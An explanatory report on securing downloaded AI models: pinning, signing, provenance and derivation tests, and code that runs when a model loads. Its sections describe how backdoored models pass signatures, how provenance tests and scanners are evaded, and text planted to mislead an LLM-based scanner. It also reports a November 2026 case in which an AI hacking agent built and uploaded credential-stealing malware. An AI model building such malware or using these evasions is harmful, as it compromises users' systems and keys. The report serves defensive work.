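The files published under a name can also change while the account stays the same. Most changes are honest corrections, but Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found an attacker who altered a model's chat template after uploading it. Anyone who approved the first version and later downloaded the model again by name would have received the altered one.

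### Pinning an exact revision

Pinning means requesting one exact revision of a repository instead of whatever its name points to today. Hugging Face keeps each repository's history with Git, a system that gives every saved state an identifier based on a hash of its contents and history. If the publisher changes a file, the new state gets a new identifier, and a program that requests the old identifier still gets the old files. If a stranger takes over an abandoned name, the new repository does not contain the pinned revision, so the download fails instead of delivering the stranger's files.

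The pin has to be the full identifier, because the repository's owner can move labels such as "main" or "v1.0" to other contents. The root hash in a signed manifest can serve as the pin on any site. It also stops anyone from substituting an older signed release, because that release has a different root hash. An organisation can write the root hash into its approval record and require a match wherever the model runs.

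Few developers seem to take this precaution, given how rarely the projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined stated a model's version. One reason may be that pinning creates work. A pinned model does not receive the publisher's corrections, so somebody has to watch for new revisions, check them and move the pin. Pinning also preserves mistakes, so a team that pins a malicious revision will keep getting the same malicious files.

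### Whom the acquirer has to trust

Every check relies on someone outside it, and attackers can aim at that person or organisation instead of the file.

| Check | Whom the acquirer trusts | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hash shown beside the download | The host | A file and hash that an intruder replaced together |
| Hash on the publisher's own site | Whoever runs that site | A bad file whose hash an intruder posted there |
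| Pinned revision | The host, to send the right contents | A revision that was already bad |
| Message authentication code | Everyone with the shared key | A forgery by any of them |
| Host's signature | The host | A change made on the host before it signed |
| Publisher's signature with its own key | The publisher and the source of the public key | A file signed with a stolen key |
| Keyless signature | The login provider and Sigstore | A file signed through a hijacked account |

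Either the host or the publisher can sign the files. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, describe the choice as a trade-off between convenience and security. Having the host sign everything is easier for publishers, but users then cannot detect changes made while the host had the files. Users can detect those changes if the publisher signs, but the publisher then has to look after the keys.

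A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made trust in the host a more pressing concern. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that run on the site). Users who had pinned hashes from before the break-in, or had signatures from the publishers, could check the files themselves, but those without an independent record had to rely on the company's statement.

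Signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or hacked distributor altering a model, as CoSAI claims, but only for users who insist on a signature. If a user also accepts unsigned models, a dishonest host can alter the files and delete the signature. The host can also offer an old release with a known flaw, and its signature will still be valid. To prevent both, an organisation has to refuse unsigned files and specify which release it wants.

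### Copies that the original signature does not cover

Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantised copy instead of the files the developer released. Quantising stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the size to roughly a quarter. Quantising also changes every file that holds the weights, so the developer's signature no longer applies to them. The person who made the copy is often someone the developer does not know.

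That person could sign the copy, but the signature would not show that the copy was faithful. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored copy. The only firm proof is to repeat the conversion from the original weights and get exactly the same file. They looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that none of the 198 containing weights recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion.

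The result sounds worse than it is. The test required a record of the environment in which the converter's software had been built, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings, and the GGUF format has no field for that. In 148 of the 198 cases the other main ingredients, the source weights and any calibration data, were available. (Calibration data shows the software which weights matter most, so that it can store those more precisely.)

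Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories. With only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. They then added one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact number of bits used in each part. With these additions, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Converters could therefore make most of their work checkable by also publishing these details.

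An approximate comparison is not a safe substitute for an exact one, because legitimate conversions on different computers can differ slightly from rounding, and an attacker can hide small changes among those differences. A statistical test by Liu and Tsai caught evenly scattered changes once they affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but it missed a small change aimed at one part of the model.

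An organisation with enough memory and disk space can avoid the problem by downloading the developer's signed weights, verifying them and making the quantised copy itself. It then has to trust only the conversion software, and can sign the result for its own use.

### How many publishers sign and how many users verify

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the CoSAI paper, and HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the same standard. NVIDIA could make signing part of its own release process because it both publishes the models and runs the catalogue, whereas a hub with hundreds of thousands of independent publishers has to persuade or require them to sign.

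There appears to be no recent count for Hugging Face. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined signatures there before OMS existed and found that only 20.2% were sound. The rest failed for reasons such as a missing, expired or revoked key. Even the sound ones offered limited protection, because they covered individual changes to a repository, not the complete set of files, and signed changes could be mixed with unsigned ones.

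The same study compared Hugging Face with three registries for ordinary software. On Maven, which requires signatures, almost every package had one, but only 68.5% of the signatures were sound. On Docker Hub, which provides a dedicated signing tool, all the signatures were sound. News of major attacks had no visible effect on how many people signed. If model publishers behave the same way, a signing requirement and a good tool from the hub will improve signing more than reports of fake models will.

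Even less is known about how many users verify signatures. No survey seems to have counted them, but the available tools suggest that few do so routinely. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that although publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, verification during download "remains manual". Some software checks a model's signature automatically before a server starts, and Red Hat includes it in a commercial product, but administrators have to install it and mark the servers it should cover.

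### Signed models can still be harmful

A valid signature shows who released a set of files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the files are safe. The people behind the fake Qwen2 models could have signed all 31 repositories, and every signature would have been valid under their own identity. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can also sign claims about test results or attestations about training, but the signature proves only that the publisher made them.

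Reputable publishers can also release harmful models. An employee might tamper with the weights after training but before signing, which is why CoSAI advises signing as early as possible and again at publication. Dhekne says that a model that was malicious when someone first saved it will pass every later Modelstamp check. A developer who trains on poisoned data without realizing it will sign the resulting backdoored model in good faith.

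## Tracing how a model was made and what it descends from

A signature identifies a model's publisher, but the publisher may have started from another developer's model, which may itself be based on an earlier one. The acquirer inherits the results of all their work, including the data they used and the licence terms they set. To trace this history, the acquirer can read what the publisher has declared about it, or compare the model with possible ancestors and infer whether they are related.

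### What publishers declare

| Record | Contents | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A description of the model's purpose, training data, test results and limits, mostly in prose | The publisher |
| Base-model tag | The model this one started from, and whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge (a blend of several models' weights) | The publisher |
| AI bill of materials | The model's ingredients, licence and documentation, in a form that software can read | Whoever compiled it, often from the publisher's own page |
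| Attestation | The inputs and output of one step, such as training | The signer, usually whoever runs the system that did the work |

The AI bill of materials grew out of the lists of packages that software companies keep for their programs. Its two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. A model's entry in CycloneDX has fields for its name, version, supplier and licence, a section for its ancestors, and another for model-card details such as datasets and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 has fields for how the developer trained the model, its safety risks, its energy use and any sensitive personal data, and it can link a model to the datasets used to develop it. Either format could record a model's ancestry in detail if someone entered the information.

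Publishers seldom supply enough information to trace how a model was made and what it descends from. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to build CycloneDX records from the public pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The records scored 54.3 out of 100 on average for completeness, and the best scored 68.7. About 73% gave a licence, 39% named a dataset, 17% mentioned technical limitations and 13.5% linked to a research paper. Nearly a fifth had no licence, dataset or paper.

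Even these scores overstate how complete the records are. The lowest was 46.6, because the tool can fill in basics such as the model's name and version for any repository. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. But the tool probably missed some information. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although many model cards have a section on it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. A complete record can still be inaccurate, since the tool copies what the publisher wrote.

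Attestations offer stronger evidence because each one contains the output's hash, so nobody can attach it to a different file. The best-known framework for them is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which comes from ordinary software. A SLSA-style attestation records the system that did the work, the instructions it followed and the inputs it used. The lowest SLSA level requires only that such a record exists. Higher levels require that a build service sign it and that the people whose code the service builds be unable to forge it. Some tools apply the idea to training. AIBoMGen, which Erfan and colleagues describe, produces a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes and details of the computing environment. Such records are still unusual on Hugging Face, where Jiang and colleagues found that provenance information was often incomplete and rarely signed.

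### Why nobody can check training by repeating it

An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it. If the developer has made the build reproducible, the same source code and tools produce exactly the same file every time. If the rebuilt file's hash differs from the original's, something in the original build was not as the developer described.

Training can't be verified by repeating it and comparing the resulting weights, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its answer. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The processors that train models split large sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but they grow over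 millions of updates, so two runs end with different weights even when both follow the same procedure.

Developers can force training calculations to run in a fixed order if they keep the same hardware and software and accept slower training. To repeat the training, an outsider would still need the same machines, all the data and, for a large model, millions of dollars.

If an intruder broke into a developer's training computers and planted a backdoor in a model, the model would still have a valid signature and attestation. A customer who repeated the training to check the model would get a different hash, but that wouldn't be evidence of tampering, because repeating the training of a model without a backdoor would also give a different hash.

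Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking the process in pieces. Steps that always give the same output, such as preparing the data or converting the file format, can be repeated and compared by hash. Only the training step needs an attestation. For a model that its developer trained and then quantised, an auditor would:

1. prepare the raw data again and compare the hash with that of the developer's prepared data;
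2. check that the training attestation contains this hash as an input and the hash of the trained weights as the output;
3. quantise the trained weights again and compare the hash with that of the released file.

Step 3 would show if somebody had swapped the weights between training and quantisation. The audit narrows the period in which an intruder could act undetected, but it would not reveal interference during training.

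The steps outside training can also be hard to repeat. Cesarano and Monperrus list quantisation among the repeatable ones, but Liu and Tsai could reproduce common quantised files only with an unpublished compiler setting. Most customers cannot access the raw data, so they could repeat only the last step. Cesarano and Monperrus mention two other approaches. One repeats the training and checks whether the result falls within the expected range of variation, and the other uses special processors that produce evidence of which code they ran. Neither yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

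### Turning declarations into an acceptance check

*Attesting LLM Pipelines*, by Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), proposes twelve claims that a developer should attest, six about how they trained the model and six about its release. It is a position paper, with a plan for experiments but no results yet.

| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets, their versions and how the developer sampled them | Name, version and hash |
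| Training scripts, configuration and code version | File format, with unsafe formats ruled out |
| Software packages and environment | Whether the release contains its own code |
| Training settings, such as learning rate and random seeds | Results of scans for malware and unsafe files |
| Type of processor and driver versions | Results of basic tests |
| Start and end times, and hashes of the logs and output | Permissions needed, such as network access |

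The training claims are signed attestations tied to the model's hash, and the release claims go into a CycloneDX record. An acquirer can check most of the release claims by hashing the files, scanning them again or repeating the tests, but it usually has to trust the training claims.

Software that Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate would check the claims at the entrance to the organisation's systems and allow, quarantine or block each component. For example, if a team downloaded an unsigned model in a format that can run code on loading, the gate would quarantine it until somebody converted it to a safe format or supplied the missing evidence. If the organisation also loaded the model in an isolated test environment and the model tried to contact an unknown server, the gate could block it.

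Few publishers sign their models, so a strict gate would quarantine a large share of downloads. Staff under pressure might then approve exceptions without much thought. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often exceptions occur and how many harmless components the gate stops.

A gate of this kind still depends on whoever issues the attestations. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, someone who takes over the attesting system can produce valid records for a poisoned training run. In early 2026, attackers similarly compromised the release process of LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to AI models, and published a version that stole cloud passwords and other keys. The malicious version came from the legitimate build system, so a signature from that system would not have revealed the tampering. An acquirer should therefore ask who runs the attesting system and whether the people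 training the model can alter the records.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

If the publisher has declared nothing, or the acquirer doubts the declaration, it can look for signs of descent in the model itself. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour as it was, so a derived model tends to answer more like its parent than like an unrelated model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this tendency. It needs only the models' answers, so it also works on hosted models:

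1. Choose a suspected parent and several control models that do similar work but are not ancestors of the model under test.
2. Generate many short random prompts with no obvious next word. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost any model would continue it with "be".
3. Give every prompt to every model and record the first token of each answer.
4. Work out how often the model under test agrees with the suspected parent, and how often with each control.
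5. For each control, calculate a p-value. This is the probability of seeing the suspected parent so far ahead by luck if it were really no closer than the control.
6. Compare the p-values with limits that allow for the number of comparisons. With *m* controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/*m*, the next at most 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Report a derivation only if every p-value is within its limit.

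Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the model under test agrees with the suspected parent 460 times and with three controls 420, 400 and 380 times. The p-values are about 0.036, 0.003 and 0.0001. Each is below its limit (0.05, 0.025 and 0.017 respectively), so under the test the model counts as derived from the suspected parent. If the model had agreed with the first control 430 times instead of 420, that p-value would have been about 0.09 and the result would have been inconclusive.

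Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections totaling more than 600 Hugging Face models, all with 4 billion weights or fewer. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of all real derivations. In the larger collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derivations found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of correct reports from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up weak similarities that had other causes.

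The choice of controls mattered far more. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of the reports were correct in one collection and under 10% in the other. A specialised model needs controls from the same field. Two medical models may give similar answers because they were trained on similar texts, and comparing them with general chatbots would make it look as if one descended from the other.

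### Comparing the weights themselves

An acquirer that has the files can compare the weights, which usually gives clearer results. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that feed into the next layer. Their order is arbitrary because it depends on the random numbers the developer started from, and fine-tuning normally doesn't change it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If the models are related, units in the same position tend to pair up. Pairing between unrelated models is random, so the acquirer can calculate exactly how likely the observed pairing would be by chance.

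A test of whether two models are related found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same design. The p-values for those 69 pairs were too small for the computer to store. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

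Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling its hidden units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that pairs the two models' units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that have to be shuffled together, and checks whether the pairings agree. It gives no exact probability, but it distinguished related from unrelated models in their trials. It also works on pruned models, which developers make smaller by removing parts. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

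Other methods, often called fingerprinting, give each pair of models a similarity score. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these methods on 56 models from seven families. For all six, it counted a score of at least 0.5 as a sign that two models were related.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected |
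|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity in one layer | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Which words the model attends to | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How internal activity changes between layers | 100% | 100% |

REEF's 0% means that it classified every unrelated pair as related. This is partly due to a bias in its similarity measure. When Tang and colleagues applied the measure to two sets of random numbers, it gave 0.976 out of 1, which fell to 0.001 after they corrected the bias. But even with the correction, seven separately trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other, probably because models trained on similar text develop similar internal activity.

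The single cut-off of 0.5 makes some methods look worse than they are. AttnDiff's scores averaged 0.988 for related pairs and 0.751 for unrelated pairs, so a higher cut-off would have helped it. TrFP is Tang and colleagues' own method, so others need to confirm its perfect result.

### What defeats the tests

Long retraining can make a weight-based method miss a model's ancestry. Code Llama was trained from Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, and the ICS similarity between them was only 0.02, although Zhu and colleagues' test easily detected the relationship. Pruning reduced PCS scores to between 0.02 and 0.03, while TrFP scores stayed above 0.88. After merging, the TrFP score between the merged model and each of its three parents was still about 0.8.

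Merging is a bigger problem for planted fingerprints. To plant one, a developer trains a model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, so that the developer can recognise copies later. In *DNF* (2026), one kind of fingerprint had largely vanished when the fingerprinted model made up about half of the merged model. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging quickly erased another kind, IF-SFT, but in *DNF* a version of the same method survived merging with a different model. Developers would therefore have to test a fingerprint on their own models.

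Planted fingerprints are of little use to an acquirer, who doesn't know the secret prompt. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test with a similar limitation, since it requires the order of the training examples, which outsiders have only if the developer published it. Examples a model sees late in training leave stronger traces than earlier ones, so someone who has the order can look for that pattern in another model or the text it produces.

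Resistance to deliberate evasion is harder to judge. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against people who alter a model's answers to hide its origin. Tang and colleagues trained models to evade TrFP. The models evaded it on the attacker's own test inputs but not on the owner's secret ones, so the protection depends on keeping the owner's inputs secret.

Weight-based tests do not detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The student can start from new random weights, so it need not contain any of the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent. TrFP matched the distilled models in Tang and colleagues' comparison to the right families, but this does not show that it can identify a teacher, because a student can start from one family's weights and learn from another family's answers.

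### Licences, faults and hidden teachers

Licence terms can get lost as a model passes from one developer to the next. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include a copy of the licence and to begin the model's name with "Llama". If one developer omits both and publishes the result under a more permissive licence, the next user sees only the new terms. Nikolić and colleagues describe a start-up that fine-tunes a company's model and claims to have trained it from scratch, which hides the original licence.

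In Erfan and colleagues' sample, 73% of models had a licence. If three models were each built from the one before, and each independently had that chance of having a licence, all three would have one only 39% of the time. A missing licence does not mean that a model is free to use, so an acquirer has to trace the chain back and read the terms at each step.

Lineage also shows who is affected when someone finds a fault. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset behind Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing, where feasible, models trained on the dataset. But Cesarano and Monperrus note that no software connected the dataset to all the models that came from it.

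An organisation can keep such a list for its own models and use derivation tests to fill the gaps. If 50 of its models were derived from a faulty one, Nikolić and colleagues' test would miss between five and ten of them, based on the rates they report. Comparing the models' weights should find some of those. Comparing weights can also show whether a backup model shares its weights with the model it is supposed to replace.

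Undisclosed distillation is the hardest part of a model's history to establish. It matters because a student model can pick up its teacher's errors and biases, and because some providers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Similar answers are weak evidence of distillation, since two models may agree because they learned from the same public text. Developers also have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose their training data. For an important model, the acquirer can ask the supplier to state in the contract which other models produced any of the training data. A signed training claim listing the datasets those models produced would make it easier to hold the supplier to that statement, though the claim could still omit a dataset.

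## Finding code that runs when a model is loaded

Loading a model can run code on the computer, even if the model has a valid signature and a well-documented history. The code may be inside the model file or in separate Python files that the publisher uploaded with it.

### Instructions inside a pickle file

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and it can save almost anything. It does this by storing instructions for rebuilding an object. The loading software carries out the instructions one at a time and keeps the results on a stack, a pile from which each step takes what it needs. To rebuild a table of weights, a typical file has the software:

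1. import a table-building function from PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models;
2. put the function's inputs on the stack, such as the size of the table and the location of the numbers;
3. call the function with those inputs and leave the finished table on the stack.

In step 1 the file can name almost any Python function on the computer, including one that runs operating-system commands. An attacker who names that function can run any command with the user's permissions.

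People have warned about pickle since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), but it is convenient and remains common. The paper found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file, and about 21% offered the model in no other format. Newer projects use pickle less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Some of the repositories with pickle files came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a rule against unknown publishers would not keep pickle files out.

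### Python files beside the model

If the usual loading library does not include a model's design, the publisher can define it in Python files and name those files in the settings file. When the library reads the settings, it fetches and runs those files if the user has allowed it.

In Hugging Face's libraries, users allow a model's own code to run with the trust_remote_code option, which is off by default. If a model needs its own code and the option is off, loading stops with an error, and the user can read the code before deciding. Turning the option on amounts to running a program written by the publisher. Other hubs carry the risk too, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) also covers ModelScope and OpenCSG.

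### Two fake models from November 2026

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the security firm JFrog's investigation. The model's settings file pointed to Python files that collected passwords and access keys. Two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template contained another attempt to run code. The program sent what it stole to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, and a company that uses Hugging Face would normally allow traffic to that site.

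JFrog concluded that an AI agent built for hacking and running on GPT-5.4 had made and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine and published its own access key and database password. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a supposed Mistral model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning. The malicious code was in ordinary Python files, so a pickle scanner would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

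An acceptance check that covers only the weights would miss a repository like this one. The check also needs to list every Python file and every setting that refers to one, and someone has to read that code before anyone allows it to run.

### Flaws that bypassed the safeguard

Leaving trust_remote_code off is supposed to prevent a repository's code from running. In 2026, researchers reported ways to bypass this protection in two of Hugging Face's libraries.

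Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in Transformers, the library that most derived models use. A settings field meant only for internal use could point to another repository on the hub, and the library would then download Python code from that repository and run it without a warning. This worked only if the user had installed kernels, an optional package common on machines with graphics processors.

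Version 4.56.0 introduced the flaw in August 2025, and Hugging Face removed it in version 5.3.0 in March 2026. Users downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times between those releases. Far fewer users were exposed, because the attack required the kernels package, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period, and a victim also had to load a malicious model.

Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads. Pluto Security blames the slow upgrades on poor publicity. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), did not appear until 24 May, more than 11 weeks after the fix. Sources disagree about which versions are affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0. Upgrading to 5.3.0 or later fixes the problem on either account.

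The other flaws were in Diffusers, a library for image, video and audio generators with about seven million downloads a month. It looked for custom code in one step and loaded the model in another, and Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe several ways to make the loading step run code that the check had not seen:

- The loader would run a file with one particular name, which the check ignored.
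- An attacker could change the repository between the check and the main download, a gap of about 0.3 seconds. Hitting one chosen victim this way would be very hard, but repeated brief changes to a popular repository would eventually catch somebody.
- When a user loaded a copy already on disk, the library skipped the check altogether. A GitHub user called Vancir reported this flaw, which Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, lists among the variants that share the same cause.

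The flaw with local copies matters to any organisation that downloads models once and then loads them from an internal store. Version 0.38.0, released around the end of April, moved the check to the point where the code loads. Pinning an exact revision would also have removed the risk from the 0.3-second gap, because both requests would return the same files, but it would not have protected against the specially named file.

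Zaban and Shani reported a related problem in the Transformers library. After a user had read a repository's code and allowed it to run, the library could in some cases fetch and run a newer version instead, with only a warning. Users who allow remote code therefore need to pin the code's revision as well as the model's.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A safetensors file holds only weights and their labels, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have reviewed the format's security. An organisation that accepts only safetensors files avoids the risk of a pickle file running code when it is loaded.

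Anyone who uses safetensors still has to deal with the rest of the repository. The Transformers flaw worked through the settings file, so the format of the weights made no difference. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out that when only weights are shared, users have to trust whatever arrives separately, such as the code that defines the model's design and prepares its inputs. Safetensors also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

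Publishers often leave the old pickle file in place when they add a safetensors version. In the study by Kellas and colleagues, repositories with both formats had about 1.7 billion downloads a month. A program could load the pickle by mistake, so the safest course is to copy only the safetensors file into the organisation's own store. If the repository has no safetensors file, the organisation can convert the pickle itself, but ordinary conversion involves loading the pickle once, which should happen on an isolated machine.

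Other formats safer than pickle have also had security problems. In 2025, a flaw in the loading software for Keras, another machine-learning library, let a file in its supposedly safe format run code even in safe mode. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that attackers have also hidden malware in GGUF files.

### Lists of forbidden and allowed functions

An organisation that needs a pickle file can scan it before loading it. The simplest scanners read the file's instructions without running them and compare the functions they name with a list of dangerous ones. These scanners miss any dangerous function not on the list, and they can miss a listed function that the file calls indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built a model to exploit each gap, and both models got past two leading scanners. Outside the laboratory, at least two malicious models on the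 Hugging Face hub evaded detection, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*.

The opposite approach is to list the functions a file may use and block all others. PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, does this and would have blocked the pickle files in the fake Llama model. But it also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that the loader would reject. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their users' models will load, which leaves those users relying on scanners again.

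PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model needs, and blocks all others during loading. In tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Of the 51 harmless models it blocked, 36 belonged to YOLO, a family of image-recognition models that rely on functions an attacker could also use.

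An attacker can evade a list of allowed functions, but doing so is hard. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm. *ShadowPickle* (2026) evaded several scanners and also exposed a weakness in allowed lists.

Qin and colleagues compared three existing scanners with their own tool, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | How it decides | Malicious files caught, out of 92 | Harmless files flagged |
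|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a forbidden list | 76 | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 85 | 28.7% |
| Fickling | An allowed list | 82 | 99.5% |
| DITTO | How the file uses each function | 92 | 0.7% |

The table counts a malicious file as missed if the scanner could not read it. Qin and colleagues leave such files out of their error rates, and by their measure PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed nothing. The percentages for harmless files cover only those the scanner could read. ModelScan's low figure is less impressive than it looks, because ModelScan failed to read about a fifth of the whole collection.

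Fickling flagged nearly everything because its standard list permits only a few basic functions. When Digregorio and colleagues used Fickling's protection for loading machine-learning models on a different collection, it flagged 37.8% of the harmless models. A comparison of scanners should therefore include each tool's settings as well as its name.

### Files that scanners cannot read

In 2025, *The Art of Hide and Seek*, by Liu, Meng and colleagues, showed that attackers could get malicious pickle files past the leading scanners. One reason is that pickle data can sit inside several kinds of archive or compressed file, and a scanner uses its own code to find it there. If the machine-learning library can open a kind of file that the scanner can't, the file loads normally without having been scanned.

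The problem persisted after the paper was published. Qin and colleagues made seven test files on the same principle, and the latest versions of ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not scan any of them. Qin and colleagues also found a new gap involving a rarely used way of importing functions, and built two files to test it. ModelScan did not flag either file, and Fickling crashed. PickleScan flagged both, but only because they used an import it did not recognise.

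The safest rule is to treat "could not scan" as a failed check, though this also rejects harmless files that the scanner can't read. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular repositories, 685 had no valid scan result on Hugging Face. They inspected all 685 by hand and found nothing malicious.

### Judging how a file uses a function

The same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's getattr, for example, retrieves a named part of an object. YOLO models use it to fetch part of their own detector, while an attacker could use it to reach a function that runs commands. A scanner that checks only the function's name has to flag both uses or neither. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the popular files "unsafe", most of them YOLO models, but Qin and colleagues found that all 21 were harmless.

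DITTO takes the use of each function into account:

1. It lets the machine-learning library find the pickle data, so it reads whatever the library would read. It then steps in before the instructions run.
2. It works through the instructions, carrying out the routine ones and only recording those that would import, call or alter something outside PyTorch's allowed list.
3. It discards the steps that have no connection with a risky function. On average this shortens the record by almost 90%.
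4. A language model reads what is left and judges whether it is consistent with rebuilding a model.

DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model it uses. It normally uses a DeepSeek model, which caught all 92 malicious files in each of three runs but produced 20 false alarms over the three runs. In seven of those alarms, the model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes.

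An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this kind, but that is weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. DITTO also requires the name of the loading function the user intends to call. A scan takes about four seconds, compared with a fifth of a second for the older tools, but that is fast enough for an organisation that checks a few models a week.

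*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) presents a detector that extracts features of the structure and meaning of a file's instructions, then uses a trained classifier to decide whether the file is malicious. It doesn't run the file and, unlike PickleBall, doesn't need a separate list for each library. Learned detectors depend on their training examples, so they may classify a new kind of attack as harmless.

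### Watching a model load

Digregorio and colleagues load a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching anything valuable, and record every request to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting another program or contacting a server. Loading a model needs few kinds of action, and these vary little between models. Their tool, RE-MOAT, therefore has a short list of expected actions for each library, with 27 different entries in all, and reports any other action.

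They drew up the list from about 1,600 models and then tried the tool on three collections:

- **Demonstration attacks.** It caught all 31, including some that act only when the model is in use. Many exploited flaws in Keras for which the tool had no specific rules.
- **Real files from Hugging Face.** It flagged 23 of 77,974, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious.
- **The PickleBall models, with a few corrections.** It flagged none of the 254 harmless models but missed 21 of the 80 labelled malicious. PickleBall missed none of the 80 and refused 52 harmless ones.

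Digregorio and colleagues argue that the 21 missed models are not really malicious. Eighteen only print a message, and the other three fail or never run their code. An acquirer may still want to know about them, since a model that prints an unexpected message has run code that someone put in it, and a later version could do more than print a message.

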